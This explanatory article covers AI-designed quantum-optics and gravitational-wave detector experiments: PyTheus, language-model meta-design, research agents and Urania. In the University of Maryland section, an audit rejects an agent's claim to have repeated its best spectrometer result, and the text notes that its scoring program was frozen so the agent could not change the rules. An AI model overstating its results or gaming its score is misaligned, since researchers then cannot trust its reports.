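- a–b and c–d produce photons in level 0.
- a–c and b–d produce photons in level 1.
- a–d produces photons in level 0, and b–c in level 1.

The detectors must register one photon in every path, so two sources have to fire and their edges must cover each vertex exactly once. Mathematicians call such a set of edges a perfect matching. If a–b and a–c fire, for example, path a receives two photons and path d receives none, so the experimenters discard the event.

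This graph has three perfect matchings. Edges a–b and c–d give |0000⟩, a–c and b–d give |1111⟩, and a–d and b–c give the unwanted term |0110⟩. The amplitude of each term is the product of its two edge weights, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

Let x, y and z be the amplitudes of |0000⟩, |1111⟩ and |0110⟩. The fidelity with the target is

F = (x + y)² / [2(x² + y² + z²)]

At the start, all three are 0.01 and F is 0.67. If the program halves the weight of a–d, z falls to 0.005 and F rises to 0.89. When the weight of a–d is zero, F is 1. The program can then delete a–d, and also b–c, which no longer belongs to any perfect matching. If it also deleted a–b, only |1111⟩ would remain and F would drop to 0.5, so it must keep that edge.

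The finished graph is a square with four edges. An experimenter can build it with four crystals whose paths overlap, on a photonic chip, or with ordinary beam splitters on a table.

PyTheus usually starts with far more edges. With two levels, a source between two paths can have four combinations of colours, so a complete graph of four vertices has 24 edges and 48 perfect matchings. The program alternates between gradient descent and deleting edges until any further deletion would worsen the score too much. This gives a small graph that people can read, although usually nobody can prove that it is the smallest possible.

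The graph picture also shows a limit of this kind of experiment. For more than four photons, any graph with three perfect matchings that share no edges also has a fourth perfect matching. A six-photon, three-level GHZ state therefore comes with an unwanted term. One remedy is to weaken the three edges that make up the unwanted matching. If all nine edges have a weight of 0.1, the fidelity is 0.75. Reducing the weights of those three edges to 0.03 raises the fidelity to 0.997, but makes the wanted events 11 times rarer. Weakening them much further would let accidental four-pair emissions dominate. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues also give an exact solution with two extra "helper" photons, in which the unwanted terms cancel.

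### The hundred designs

The hundred designs are proposals for experiments that the researchers had not found in any earlier paper. Many produce entangled states, including three-photon GHZ states with four, five and six levels. Others prepare the encoded states that quantum computers need for error correction, or imitate the quantum states of magnetic materials. The collection also includes communication schemes, measurements and logic gates, one of which acts on three photons without auxiliary photons.

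People contributed to some of these results after the program had finished. One design performs a measurement for the "mean king's problem", a puzzle from 1987 in which a player must deduce the result of a king's secret measurement. PyTheus found a setup that recognises one quantum state. While translating the graph into optical parts, the researchers noticed that extra detectors at unused exits would let it recognise several others, which was enough to solve the two-level version of the puzzle.

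In another case, the researchers saw a pattern in two of the program's graphs and extended it by hand into a general recipe for a whole family of states. Later programs search for such recipes directly.

### Entangling photons without entanglement swapping

The best-known PyTheus design is an alternative to entanglement swapping, a method proposed in 1993 for entangling two photons that have never interacted. Swapping begins with two entangled pairs from different sources. Alice keeps one photon from the first pair and Bob keeps one from the second. The other two photons go to a station between Alice and Bob, where a joint measurement called a Bell-state measurement projects them into an entangled state. This entangles Alice's photon with Bob's. Physicists first observed swapping in 1998, and plans for quantum networks rely on it.

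The scheme has three requirements: entangled pairs at the start, a Bell-state measurement, and the detection of both partner photons.

Krenn's student Sören Arlt used PyTheus to look for the best way to do the same job. The target was an entangled pair in paths a and d, with two helper photons in b and c. The researchers removed every edge between a and d from the starting graph, so that no source could send photons to both Alice and Bob. The resulting design looked nothing like the 1993 scheme. "I was convinced that it must be wrong," Krenn told Quanta Magazine. His team analysed the design mathematically and confirmed that it should work.

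The new design uses the same square as the worked example, with edges a–b, c–d, a–c and b–d. The difference is that the helper photons in b and c are always in the same level. In the laboratory version, they are always vertically polarised (V). When a–b and c–d fire, Alice's and Bob's photons are both horizontal (H). When a–c and b–d fire, both are vertical. Because the helpers look the same either way, nothing records which two sources fired, and the two possibilities form a superposition:

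(|HH⟩ + |VV⟩)/√2

This is a fully entangled state. No source has to produce an entangled pair, since each crystal emits one horizontal and one vertical photon, and a rotator adjusts the polarisation where necessary. The design also requires no joint measurement of the helpers. Swapping uses a beam splitter to erase the information about where the photons came from, whereas the overlapping paths in the new design prevent that information from arising.

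### The test in Nanjing

Wang, Hou and colleagues built the experiment at Nanjing University and reported it in *Entangling independent particles by path identity* (2024). They sent two parallel laser beams through one crystal and reflected them back through it, creating four possible photon sources. They moved mirrors to make the photons from the first and second passes overlap closely enough in time to be indistinguishable.

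The team first tested the entanglement with a Bell inequality, which combines the correlations between Alice's and Bob's results at four pairs of polariser angles. Any theory in which the photons have fixed properties and no influence travels faster than light gives at most 2, and quantum mechanics allows up to about 2.83. They measured 2.27 ± 0.08, more than three standard deviations above 2. The fidelity with the ideal entangled state was 0.868 ± 0.007.

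In a second experiment, the team ignored the photon in path c. This allowed an unwanted event in which sources a–b and b–d both fire and send two photons into b. The team suppressed it by weakening those two sources. Each wanted event uses one weak source and one strong one, but the unwanted event uses both weak sources, so it becomes much rarer.

The fidelity in this version was only 0.614 ± 0.011, but still well above 0.5, the maximum for two unentangled photons. According to the team's formula, the unwanted event should account for only about 3 per cent of the state, so most of the lost fidelity must have other causes.

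The same formula implies a practical limitation of the design. The detectors in b and c can also register one photon each when the other two photons both go to Alice or both go to Bob. With four equally strong sources, this accounts for half of the cases in which b and c each register one photon. Alice and Bob therefore have to detect their own photons to know that they shared an entangled pair, and detection destroys the photons. A network that needs to store entangled photons for later use would have to overcome this.

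Krenn is a co-author of the Nanjing paper, so the test was not fully independent of the group that made the design. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2022 paper in which another group entangled independent photons without swapping, using a network of beam splitters, a method related to but distinct from the PyTheus design.

### In what sense the designs beat human ones

No human had designed an experiment for the three-level GHZ state before MELVIN did. Nora Tischler, then a doctoral student in Zeilinger's group, told Scientific American that such an experiment would not exist without the algorithm. Aephraim Steinberg, a physicist in Toronto who was not involved, said that, to his knowledge, no human had thought of the many-crystal interference setups in the decades since the two-crystal versions. Eric Cavalcanti of Griffith University was more reserved, saying that such programs were still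 far from having truly new ideas. MELVIN did reuse an existing principle, in a combination that people had overlooked.

The new scheme for entanglement swapping is simpler than the human design from 1993. It starts without entangled pairs, omits the Bell-state measurement, and can work with one detected helper photon instead of two. Wang and colleagues did not run the 1993 scheme on the same equipment, so their figures do not show which method produces better entanglement or more of it per hour. One drawback of the new scheme is that the phase between its overlapping paths must stay steady, and the team saw it drifting in the data.

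PyTheus found further savings in more complicated versions. Swapping three entangled pairs at once takes six helper photons if an experimenter runs the standard scheme three times in parallel, but only four with the program's design. For two pairs with three levels each, the program's design needs six instead of eight. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues call the parallel arrangement a "naive baseline", and a human expert who set out to save photons might also have improved on it.

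None of the experiments that were built measured anything more precisely than a human-designed experiment had. The University of Vienna's statement that AI-designed experiments "enable more precise results" must therefore be based on other work, such as designs for sensors and detectors.

Laboratories have built only a small share of the experiments the programs have proposed. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) credits MELVIN's approach with a dozen new experiments in several laboratories. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues wrote that year that most experimental groups had not yet adopted automated design, partly because existing programs were closed-source or too specialised. They released PyTheus to change this. New designs have continued to appear. *Automated discovery of high-dimensional multipartite entanglement with photons that never interacted* (2025) extends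 the alternative to entanglement swapping to GHZ states shared between two places, and to encoded states that can reveal errors.

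## Language models that write programs for whole families of experiments

PyTheus designs one experiment at a time. Physicists who want a six-photon version of a four-photon state have to run the search again, and the computing time rises steeply with the number of photons. PyTheus's developers once avoided repeating the search by working out a general recipe by hand.

In *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models*, Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write general recipes of this kind, an approach they call meta-design. The model writes a short Python program with one variable, N. The program gives the setup for the smallest experiment in a family when N = 0, the next size up when N = 1, and so on. The researchers compare this to a drawing program that repeats "draw a line, then turn by 360/N degrees" N times, which produces a triangle, a square or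 a hundred-sided figure depending on N.

### How the researchers trained and tested the model

Hardly any such recipes existed for a model to learn from, so the researchers generated their own examples. They started from programs because calculating the quantum states that a program produces is easy, while finding a program that produces given states is hard. A computer wrote random programs according to simple rules, ran each one for N = 0, 1 and 2, and calculated the three resulting states. Each training example gave the three states as the question and the program as the answer. Generating 56 million examples took about 50,000 hours of processor time.

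The model learned from random programs, without seeing any experiment designed by a person. It has about 133 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small for a language model, and was trained on four graphics processors. A model trained on photons with three levels can struggle with two-level states, even though these look easier, so the researchers combined several sets of examples with different restrictions.

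The model's input was the first three states of a family, usually with four, six and eight photons. For the two-level GHZ family, the input begins with the four-photon state, `+1[xxxx] +1[yyyy]`, where x and y stand for the two levels. The six- and eight-photon states follow in the same notation. The model then wrote a program piece by piece, with some randomness, so repeated attempts gave different programs. It produced 800 to 2,500 programs for each family in four hours on one graphics card.

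Ordinary software then ran the programs for N = 0 to 4 and compared each resulting state with the target. The model had received no examples for N = 3 and N = 4 (ten and twelve photons), so these sizes were the real test. Gragera Garcés (2026) points out in the *Physics World* article *Meta-design* that the model cannot verify its own answers. The method depends on this separate check to find a correct program among hundreds of wrong ones.

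### A program for GHZ states

The following program is a simplified reconstruction of a solution for the GHZ family. The command `C(p1, p2, m1, m2, w)` comes from the paper. It places a photon-pair source with weight w between paths p1 and p2, with the two photons in levels m1 and m2.

```python
def construct_setup(N):
    n = 2*N + 4                      # number of photon paths
    for i in range(0, n, 2):
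        C(i, i+1, 0, 0, 1)           # both photons in level 0
        C(i+1, (i+2) % n, 1, 1, 1)   # both photons in level 1
```

The symbol `% n` makes the numbering return to path 0 after the last path, which closes the sources into a ring.

| | N = 0 | N = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Photon paths | 0 to 3 | 0 to 5 |
| Level-0 sources | 0–1, 2–3 | 0–1, 2–3, 4–5 |
| Level-1 sources | 1–2, 3–0 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–0 |
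| State, before normalisation | \|0000⟩ + \|1111⟩ | \|000000⟩ + \|111111⟩ |

With N = 0, the program gives the same square of four sources as the earlier PyTheus example. With N = 1, it gives a hexagon. In both cases, every detector must register exactly one photon. If the photon in path 0 comes from source 0–1, that source also fills path 1, so source 1–2 cannot fire. Path 2 must then get its photon from source 2–3, and so on around the ring until all the level-0 sources have fired. If the photon in path 0 comes from the other source, all the level-1 sources fire instead. These are the only two possible outcomes for any N.

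This argument proves that the program is correct for every size, which testing up to twelve photons could not do. Not every size is practical, though, because each additional photon pair makes the wanted events rarer.

### Six families out of twenty

Arlt and colleagues tested the model on 20 families of states that physicists had already studied for other reasons. People had worked out general recipes for four of them: GHZ states, W states (in which exactly one photon is in level 1) and two families made of separate entangled pairs. The model found correct programs for all four. According to Gragera Garcés, one of these programs used a completely different strategy from the known one.

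The model solved two of the 16 families without a known recipe. One imitates a chain of atoms in which each highly excited atom prevents its neighbours from becoming excited. The photon state therefore contains every combination without two neighbouring 1s. In the four-photon version, three photons carry the pattern and the fourth always stays in level 0, which leaves 000, 001, 010, 100 and 101. The six-photon version has 8 combinations and the eight-photon version has 13, and a correct program must produce all of them and no others.

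The other new recipe is for the Majumdar–Ghosh model, a chain of magnetic atoms in which each atom interacts with its neighbour and half as strongly with the atom after that. In both cases, the setups contain blocks of sources that repeat as the number of photons grows. These blocks correspond to lines inside the program's loop, which makes the pattern easier for a physicist to recognise.

For six more families, the best program reproduced the three given states but failed at ten photons. The program for the "Dyck 1" states, for instance, left out some of the required combinations in the larger versions, and its setups contained crystals that contributed nothing. Three examples do not determine how a pattern continues. A sequence that starts 1, 2, 4 could continue to 8 by doubling or to 7 by adding one more each time. Arlt and colleagues suggest training on more than three states, which would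 reduce the ambiguity but could not remove it.

In four of the remaining eight families, the model matched only the first two states, and in the other four it matched only the first. Some of these failures may have been unavoidable, because nobody knows whether the available photon sources can produce every state in these families.

As of April 2026, no laboratory had built any of the experiments, according to Gragera Garcés. The new recipes had passed only calculations.

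### What general models have done since

Arlt and colleagues had these results by June 2024, but *Nature Machine Intelligence* did not publish the work until February 2026. Their small, specialised model is now a poor guide to what language models can do. General models have become far stronger, and researchers increasingly use them as agents that can run software, read the results and try again.

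*Towards autonomous quantum physics research using LLM agents* (Arlt, Gu and Krenn, 2025) describes AI-Mandel, a system that uses copies of OpenAI's general model o4-mini to propose research ideas. One copy suggests an idea after reading the abstracts of three random physics papers. Other copies reject ideas that seem old or infeasible, and another translates accepted ideas into instructions for PyTheus. PyTheus returned designs for 184 of the 187 accepted ideas, which shows that those ideas were specific enough to carry out but gives little indication of their value. The researchers picked the seven most promising and developed two into papers. One of these extends the new alternative to entanglement swapping to the encoded states that protect quantum computers from errors.

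*Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (Lahiri and Marquardt, December 2026) applies a general model to a task close to meta-design. The model writes Python programs for quantum computer circuits, and where possible one program covers several sizes of an error-correcting code. The circuits have to be fault-tolerant, meaning that a few faulty operations must not spread into an error too large for the code to correct.

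The model needs no special training for this. It can run its own Python code and call a verifier, which checks every combination of faults up to the number the error-correcting code should tolerate. The search keeps the best programs and gives them back to the model to improve. Lahiri and Marquardt report that the search consistently found fault-tolerant circuits for their chosen tasks. Unlike the 2024 model, which had to produce the right program in one attempt, this one can find and correct its mistakes.

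### Six projects at the University of Maryland

Some agents specialise in one field, such as GRACE in particle detectors and ADAPT in gravitational-wave instruments. In *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026) wanted a method for experimental physics in general. They gave commercial models, including versions of Claude and GPT, a set of written procedures called PhysKit. A researcher and an agent first agree on a goal, the limits and a scoring program. They then freeze the scoring program so that the agent cannot raise its score by changing the rules. The agent then proposes solutions, tests them and records the results, often for many hours without help.

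The group tried this on six of its own projects.

| Project | Main result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Microwave waveguide | A design ready for manufacture | Simulation |
| Quantum control sequence | A robust sequence with almost 30 times less error than a published one | Simulation |
| Setting up a magnetic resonance spectrometer | Frequency precision of about 1 hertz | Live hardware |
| Explaining the light from a defect in boron nitride | A better fit than two published models | Measured data |
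| Reconstructing electric currents from magnetic images | 33 per cent less error than the group's earlier neural network | Synthetic data |
| Reading the states of 2,178 tiny magnets | Fewer than 2 per cent misidentified | Measured images |

Only the waveguide and the control sequence are new designs. The spectrometer project was parameter tuning, and the other three were about analysing data.

The waveguide has to deliver microwaves to a flake of boron nitride. Where a boron atom is missing from the crystal, electrons act as a small magnetic sensor. Its two resonances overlap when the magnetic field is close to zero. Ordinary microwaves drive both, which hides the signal, but circularly polarised microwaves mainly drive one. Another group had published a cross-shaped waveguide for this purpose, but not in enough detail for the Maryland group to copy it.

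The agent's score was the strength of the circularly polarised field at the flake for a given amplifier power. The copper tracks and gaps had to be at least 100 micrometres wide, because the group's milling machine could not cut finer ones. The board had to fit within 50.8 millimetres, leave a clear view of the flake and run on a single 16-watt amplifier. The agent could choose the layout, the board material and all the copper dimensions.

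The agent simulated 313 different designs in six days, and the researchers corrected its physics twice. The final design is a symmetric copper cross, which was a human idea, with four tracks that meet at the flake. In simulation, it turns the sensor's spins by half a revolution in 4.2 nanoseconds, faster than in many earlier experiments. Its field is 2.7 times as strong as that of the best design from the agent's first round. This figure measures the agent's progress and doesn't compare its design with a human one.

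The agent found one unexpected improvement. A hole about a millimetre wide in the metal layer beneath the flake strengthened the field by 3 to 15 per cent in all 13 pairs of boards that tested the effect at the final track width, probably because the metal would otherwise carry a current that opposes the field. The design still has a weakness, because the cross reflects 81 per cent of the microwave power that reaches it. The agent tried 4,896 circuits as a remedy, but none met the specification, so the design needs an extra component, an isolator, to deal with the reflected power. In October 2026, the group was still manufacturing and testing the device.

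**The control sequence** protects a group of spins from disturbances, including their effects on one another. At each of up to 96 time steps, the experimenter either waits or turns all the spins by a quarter revolution in one of four ways. These five choices per step give about 10⁶⁷ full-length sequences. Another group had already found the baseline sequence, yxx48, with reinforcement learning and confirmed in experiments that it works.

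The score was R = −ln(1 − F), where F measures how close the spins come to an undisturbed state. Each extra point divides the error, 1 − F, by about 2.7. The agent reached 15.77 in three hours and then stopped making progress. A researcher told it to consult the literature, which led to a sequence with a score of 17.96. Later, the agent wrote up the remaining problem for a second model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, which after an hour returned a sequence called W_rev. Its score of 19.49 corresponds to an error 753 times smaller than that of yxx48.

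W_rev was still the wrong sequence to choose. The scoring simulation used three spins in the same field, whereas spins in a real material experience slightly different fields. When the researchers added random field differences a quarter as strong as the coupling between the spins, W_rev performed worse than yxx48. Another sequence, B1, which had scored only 16.17, beat yxx48 at every level of disorder they tried and in all 23 of the other robustness tests. The agent had warned that W_rev did better than B1 in only two of those 23. The group plans to try the sequences in the laboratory.

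A high score was also misleading in the boron nitride project. The agent tested 101 models of how the defect absorbs and emits light, and six times it rejected the model with the best score so far. Five of those models made worse predictions for laser powers left out of the fit, and one was physically inconsistent. The model it finally chose fits the measurements much better than the group's own model, but two of its features have no counterpart yet in theoretical calculations.

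**The spectrometer project** was the only one in which an agent controlled laboratory equipment. The spectrometer uses a diamond sensor to measure the frequency at which hydrogen nuclei in a tiny water sample respond to radio pulses. The researchers gave the agent safety limits and an eight-step procedure that didn't specify any settings. The agent worked unattended for 20.8 hours and ran 151 experiments. It made its first scored measurement after 3.2 hours, on a job that takes an expert about ten hours of concentrated work.

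The agent's best ten-minute run had an uncertainty of 0.97 hertz, but the median of ten runs at the same settings was 1.47 hertz. An independent audit rejected the agent's claim to have repeated its record. The audit also found that the agent had stopped adjusting one setting while the results were still improving.

The six projects can't be used to estimate a success rate, because Reed and colleagues chose them to show what the method can do. In all six, the researchers found that checking the agents' work took considerable time and expertise, and had generally replaced the technical work as the slowest step. They consider automatically constructing new experiments out of reach for now.

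## New layouts for gravitational-wave detectors

The best-documented gains in precision from AI-designed experiments are in gravitational-wave detectors, and so far these gains exist only in simulation. Krenn and colleagues described their search for new detector layouts in a preprint in December 2023 and published the work in *Physical Review X* in April 2025. They compared the designs from their program, Urania, with LIGO Voyager, a human-designed plan for a future version of LIGO.

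### How a detector senses a wave

In a LIGO detector, the two halves of the laser beam travel along the arms and meet again at the beam splitter. Operators set the distances so that the returning light waves almost cancel at the output, which physicists call the dark port. When a gravitational wave changes the lengths of the arms, it slightly shifts the arrival time of one half relative to the other, and the light at the output changes.

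The first wave that LIGO detected had a peak strain, or relative change in length, of about 10⁻²¹. In a four-kilometre arm, this is a change of 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, about 1/400 of the diameter of a proton.

The detector enlarges this effect by keeping the light in the arms for longer. An extra mirror near the start of each arm makes the light travel back and forth about 300 times, so the arm acts as if it were 1,200 kilometres long, according to *Generative Optical Design*, a web page from Rana Adhikari's group, Caltech Experimental Gravity. Adhikari wrote the 2025 paper with two others. A mirror at the laser input returns unused light to the arms, and one at the output changes how strongly the detector responds at different frequencies. Even so, the shift between the two halves of the light is only about a billionth of a wavelength.

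Strain sensitivity varies with frequency, so physicists plot it as a curve. They give it in strain per root hertz because random noise grows with the square root of the bandwidth. A lower curve means the detector can register weaker waves.

### Two quantum noises

Light reaches the detector as photons that arrive at irregular intervals. If an average of 10,000 photons arrive in a given period, the actual number typically varies by about 100, or 1 per cent. With a million photons, it varies by about 1,000, or 0.1 per cent. This variation, called shot noise, hides small changes in brightness. A more powerful laser delivers more photons and so reduces the noise as a share of the total.

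The photons also push on the mirrors. They arrive irregularly, so the push fluctuates and the mirrors jitter, which looks like a change in the length of the arms. A more powerful laser increases this radiation-pressure noise.

Miao, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Quantum Limits of Interferometer Topologies for Gravitational Radiation Detection*, combine the two noises in one formula for a detector of LIGO's type:

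S = ½ (K + 1/K) × h_SQL²

S is the noise power, and its square root is the strain noise on the sensitivity curve. K measures how strongly the light disturbs the mirrors and is proportional to the laser power in the arms. The K term is radiation-pressure noise, and the 1/K term is counting noise. The sum is smallest when K = 1, where the strain noise equals h_SQL, the "standard quantum limit":

h_SQL = √(8ħ / (mΩ²L²))

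Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects, m is the mass of a mirror, L is the length of an arm, and Ω is the frequency multiplied by 2π. For 40-kilogram mirrors and four-kilometre arms, the limit at 100 hertz is about 1.8 × 10⁻²⁴ per root hertz. The table shows what happens at a fixed frequency when the laser power is too low or too high by a factor of four.

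| K | Radiation-pressure part of S | Counting part of S | Strain noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 0.125 | 2 | 1.46 × h_SQL |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 × h_SQL |
| 4 | 2 | 0.125 | 1.46 × h_SQL |

K also depends on frequency. A slow push moves a heavy mirror much more than a fast one does, so K is large at low frequencies and small at high ones. Radiation pressure therefore dominates the quantum noise at low frequencies and photon counting dominates it at high ones, so a single laser power can be ideal for only one frequency.

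Heavier mirrors and longer arms lower the limit itself. Squeezed light also helps, but it should have steadier brightness at low frequencies, to reduce the push on the mirrors, and a steadier phase at high frequencies, to reduce the counting noise. Since 2023 LIGO has achieved this by sending the light, before it enters the detector, through a 300-metre filter cavity, a pair of facing mirrors that affects each frequency differently. Voyager's plan includes the same technique.

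### From hundreds of kilometres to a small grid

Adhikari, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, led LIGO's detector optimisation team in the mid-2000s. He told Quanta Magazine that the first searches had no limits, so the program could propose a detector that stretched over hundreds of kilometres and contained thousands of lenses, mirrors and lasers. People could not make sense of the results, which he said had no symmetry and "looked like alien things or AI things".

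The published search had much tighter limits. No light path could be longer than LIGO's arms, and every design had to fit into a small square grid that the researchers call a quasi-universal interferometer. Each cell of the grid has a beam splitter or a one-way device in the middle and a mirror on each of its four sides. Lasers or sources of squeezed light feed the grid from three edges, and the detector is at the fourth.

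A three-by-three grid of cells has up to 187 adjustable numbers, a four-by-four grid has 310, and a five-by-five grid has 463. The program removes a part by moving its transmission to an extreme value, as in the earlier example with three beam splitters.

Urania ran 1,000 optimisations at a time. Each one followed the slope of the score and also estimated how that slope was changing, which allows larger and better-aimed steps. Some started from designs that had done well in another frequency band.

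The score was based on the logarithm of the strain noise, summed over the chosen band. Large improvements in part of the band can therefore make up for small ones elsewhere. For example, a design that halves the noise at every frequency gets the same score as one that cuts it to a quarter in half of the band and leaves the rest unchanged.

In five of the best searches for a detector of colliding neutron stars, the score hardly changed for long periods and then jumped. Krenn and colleagues interpret each jump as the moment when the search found a new technique, which it then refined.

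The finished designs were still too complicated to build. Pruning usually removed most of the lasers and squeezers, and the researchers then simplified the most promising designs further. If part of a design only delivered steady laser light to the rest, they replaced it with a laser of the same strength and phase. They also shortened long cavities and replaced some cavities with single mirrors.

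### Gains in each frequency band

Krenn and colleagues compared their best design for each band with the original Voyager and a version of Voyager they had re-tuned for that band. The gains are ratios of strain noise, so a gain of 2 means the detector could register a wave half as strong.

| Target | Frequency band | Largest gain over original Voyager | Largest gain over re-tuned Voyager | Average gain over re-tuned Voyager |
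|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose detector | 20–5,000 Hz | 6.8 | 4.2 | Not stated |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 9.5 | 2.2 | Not stated |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Aftermath of neutron star collisions | 800–3,000 Hz | 9.0 | 5.3 | 4.1 |

The supernova design is four times as sensitive as the re-tuned Voyager at the most favourable frequency in its band, but only 1.6 times as sensitive on average.

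A gravitational wave's amplitude is inversely proportional to the distance it has travelled. A detector twice as sensitive can therefore register the same event from twice as far away, so it covers 2³ = 8 times the volume of space. If events are spread evenly through space, it should detect eight times as many. In general, a k-fold gain in range gives k³ times the volume. The rule is less accurate for very distant sources, where the expansion of the universe affects both the volume and the waves.

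Krenn and colleagues estimate that the average gain of 1.6 would raise the rate of supernova detections by a factor of 3.8. Nobody has yet detected gravitational waves from a supernova, so the starting rate is unknown. For the aftermath of neutron star collisions, the preprint gives a factor of 68.7 for the average gain of 4.1, while later accounts, including the Caltech page, give about 50. Physicists have not yet observed these signals, which could show how matter behaves at extreme densities.

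The factor of 68.7 applies to the complicated version of the neutron star design. The researchers accepted half the sensitivity to get a layout that people could follow. If the average gain also halves, to about 2, the rate rises only about ninefold.

The general-purpose design improves mainly on Voyager's low-frequency performance, which would help detect mergers of heavy black holes. It could also pick up two neutron stars earlier as they spiral towards each other, giving telescopes more warning of the collision. According to the Caltech page, the volume of space in which black hole mergers could be detected would increase by two to five times, depending on the design. This is much less than the 74-fold increase obtained by cubing the largest gain, 4.2.

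Some press accounts applied the largest figure too widely. *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones* (2025), on Space.com, reported that the designs could expand the observable volume of the universe by a factor of 50, but that figure applies only to the signals that follow neutron star collisions. *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, a press release from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, where Krenn then worked, promised an improvement of "more than an order of magnitude" in the range of detectable signals. That claim is correct if "range" means volume, but none of the gains in the table is that large if it means distance.

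### The detector zoo

The researchers published their designs in an online collection called the Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo. The preprint repeatedly gives the number of designs as 50, but its breakdown adds up to 59: 7 general-purpose designs, 10 for early black holes, 3 for supernovae and 39 for the aftermath of neutron star collisions. The caption of a chart of the collection also gives 59.

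Two thirds of the designs in this breakdown are for neutron star collisions, and only three are for supernovae. The collection includes different grids, detector positions and length limits, so some entries may be variations on the same idea. Krenn and colleagues analysed three designs by hand and explained how they work. There is still disagreement about how well anyone understands the others.

### How the general-purpose design works

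The simplified general-purpose design has two arms at right angles, like LIGO. LIGO splits the beam from one laser between its arms, while the new design gives each arm its own laser, which shines in through that arm's most reflective mirror. Light from both arms then meets at a beam splitter in the corner, which lets 4.8 per cent of it through.

The two lasers are exactly out of step, so the ordinary laser light has opposite signs at the two exits of the beam splitter, while the signal from a gravitational wave has the same sign at both. A mirror at one exit sends the light back. At the other exit, the ordinary laser light cancels and the signal adds up.

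This arrangement responds to a gravitational wave in the same way as LIGO's, so it does not explain the gain in sensitivity. Its practical advantages are that it works with two 36-watt lasers, whereas Voyager needs one 152-watt laser, and that it has one fewer distance to control. Synchronizing two lasers precisely enough may be too difficult at present, but a builder could split the light of a single laser instead.

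The gain comes from sending the light through one-way devices into a three-kilometre filter cavity after it leaves the arms and before it reaches the detector. The cavity allows the detector to cancel radiation-pressure noise.

The cancellation is possible because the noise leaves a trace in the light. Suppose that the brightness of the light entering the arms fluctuates by a small amount a, and its phase by b. The brightness fluctuation pushes the mirrors, and their movement shifts the phase of the reflected light by −K × a. The light that comes out therefore has these two properties:

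- brightness fluctuation = a
- phase fluctuation = b − K × a + signal

An ordinary detector measures only the phase, so its result includes the radiation-pressure noise, K × a. But the brightness of the same light contains a record of a. If the detector measures the phase plus K times the brightness, the noise cancels:

(b − K × a + signal) + K × a = b + signal

Only the counting noise, b, is left. At a frequency where K is 4, the strain noise falls from 1.46 to 0.35 times the standard quantum limit. The limit applies only when the two quantum noises are independent, and here the mirrors have linked them. Physicists call this link ponderomotive squeezing.

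A detector can measure a mixture of phase and brightness by combining the output with a reference beam. The correct mixture depends on K, which changes with frequency, but the reference beam gives the same mixture at every frequency. The filter cavity solves this by shifting low and high frequencies by different amounts, so the detector measures approximately the right mixture at each frequency.

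Krenn and colleagues checked this explanation with the simulator by adding small fluctuations in brightness at the point where most of the quantum noise enters. Hardly any of the disturbance reached the detector's reading at any frequency.

The program also used the filter cavity to make the detector respond more strongly near 30 hertz. A one-way device sends a little of the cavity's light back into the main detector, where the light pressure acts on the mirrors like a weak spring. This improves sensitivity near 30 hertz by a factor of 1.4 compared with a version without the returning light.

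### The older work from Moscow

According to Quanta, Adhikari's team needed months to understand the design and concluded that the program was probably using principles that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier. *Conversion of conventional gravitational-wave interferometers into QND interferometers* (Kimble, Levin and colleagues, 2000) gives the history. Vladimir Braginsky, a Soviet physicist in Moscow, was the first to recognise the standard quantum limit, and in the mid-1970s he realised that a different kind of measurement could beat it. In the early 1990s Sergey Vyatchanin, Andrey Matsko and Zubova proposed measuring a changing mixture of phase and brightness, a technique now called variational readout.

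They did not know how to choose a different mixture for each frequency. Kimble and colleagues, who included Vyatchanin and Matsko, solved that problem in theory by sending the output through two filter cavities. They suggested building cavities about as long as the arms in the same vacuum tubes, possibly as triangles of three mirrors. A human proposal from 2000 therefore already included the long output filter that Quanta describes as a three-kilometre ring.

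Quanta adds that nobody had pursued these ideas experimentally. Nobody has built a complete detector of this kind, but *Squeezed states of light and their applications in laser interferometers*, a 2016 review, reports the first laboratory observation of ponderomotive squeezing, the effect behind the design.

The side-pumped arms also have precedents. Krenn and colleagues compare them to a 1983 design by Ronald Drever and to a more recent proposal for detecting the aftermath of neutron star collisions. The combination seems to be new, as does the use of the filter's returning light as a spring.

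Voyager filters the squeezed light that goes into the detector but not the light that comes out. Some of the new design's advantage over Voyager may therefore come from filtering the output light, an idea that human experts knew about but had left out of Voyager. Comparing the new design with a well-tuned version of the proposal from 2000 would show how much the program itself added.

Experts had reasons for leaving the idea out. In 2013, Miao, Adhikari and colleagues compared several human-designed layouts and found that filtering the output works extremely well in theory but is fragile. When light is lost on the way to the detector, unrelated noise replaces it and the cancellation is incomplete. With a loss of 20 per cent, filtering the output worked about as well as filtering the input.

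Estimates of the required precision differ widely. Kimble and colleagues thought the filter's frequency setting could be off by about 1 per cent. Miao and colleagues assumed errors of only 0.01 per cent to get a reasonable result for a filter at the output, but for a filter at the input they could show the effect of 10 per cent errors. They recommended a single input filter as the most practical upgrade.

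### Noise outside the main comparison

The gains in the table account for quantum noise and laser noise. A real detector has other sources of noise, and a better layout helps little at frequencies where one of these dominates.

**Thermal noise** is the jitter of warm mirrors and their coatings. When Krenn and colleagues calculated it for their simplified designs, they found it "unacceptably high" in those with short cavities between very light mirrors. The supernova design, for example, used mirrors of only 10 grams because light moves them easily and they can amplify the signal.

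The researchers then raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised the designs again. In a longer cavity, the beam on each mirror can be wider, which averages out more of the jitter. The supernova design now has a 17-metre cavity. In the simulation, it amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding much less noise.

This repair depends on demanding assumptions. The short cavities have to operate very close to the point where they can no longer hold a stable beam, although laboratories have run cavities even closer to it. Strong light would also heat the small mirrors, which would be hard to cool. To reach its full low-frequency gain, the general-purpose design needs better mirror coatings than the calculation assumed.

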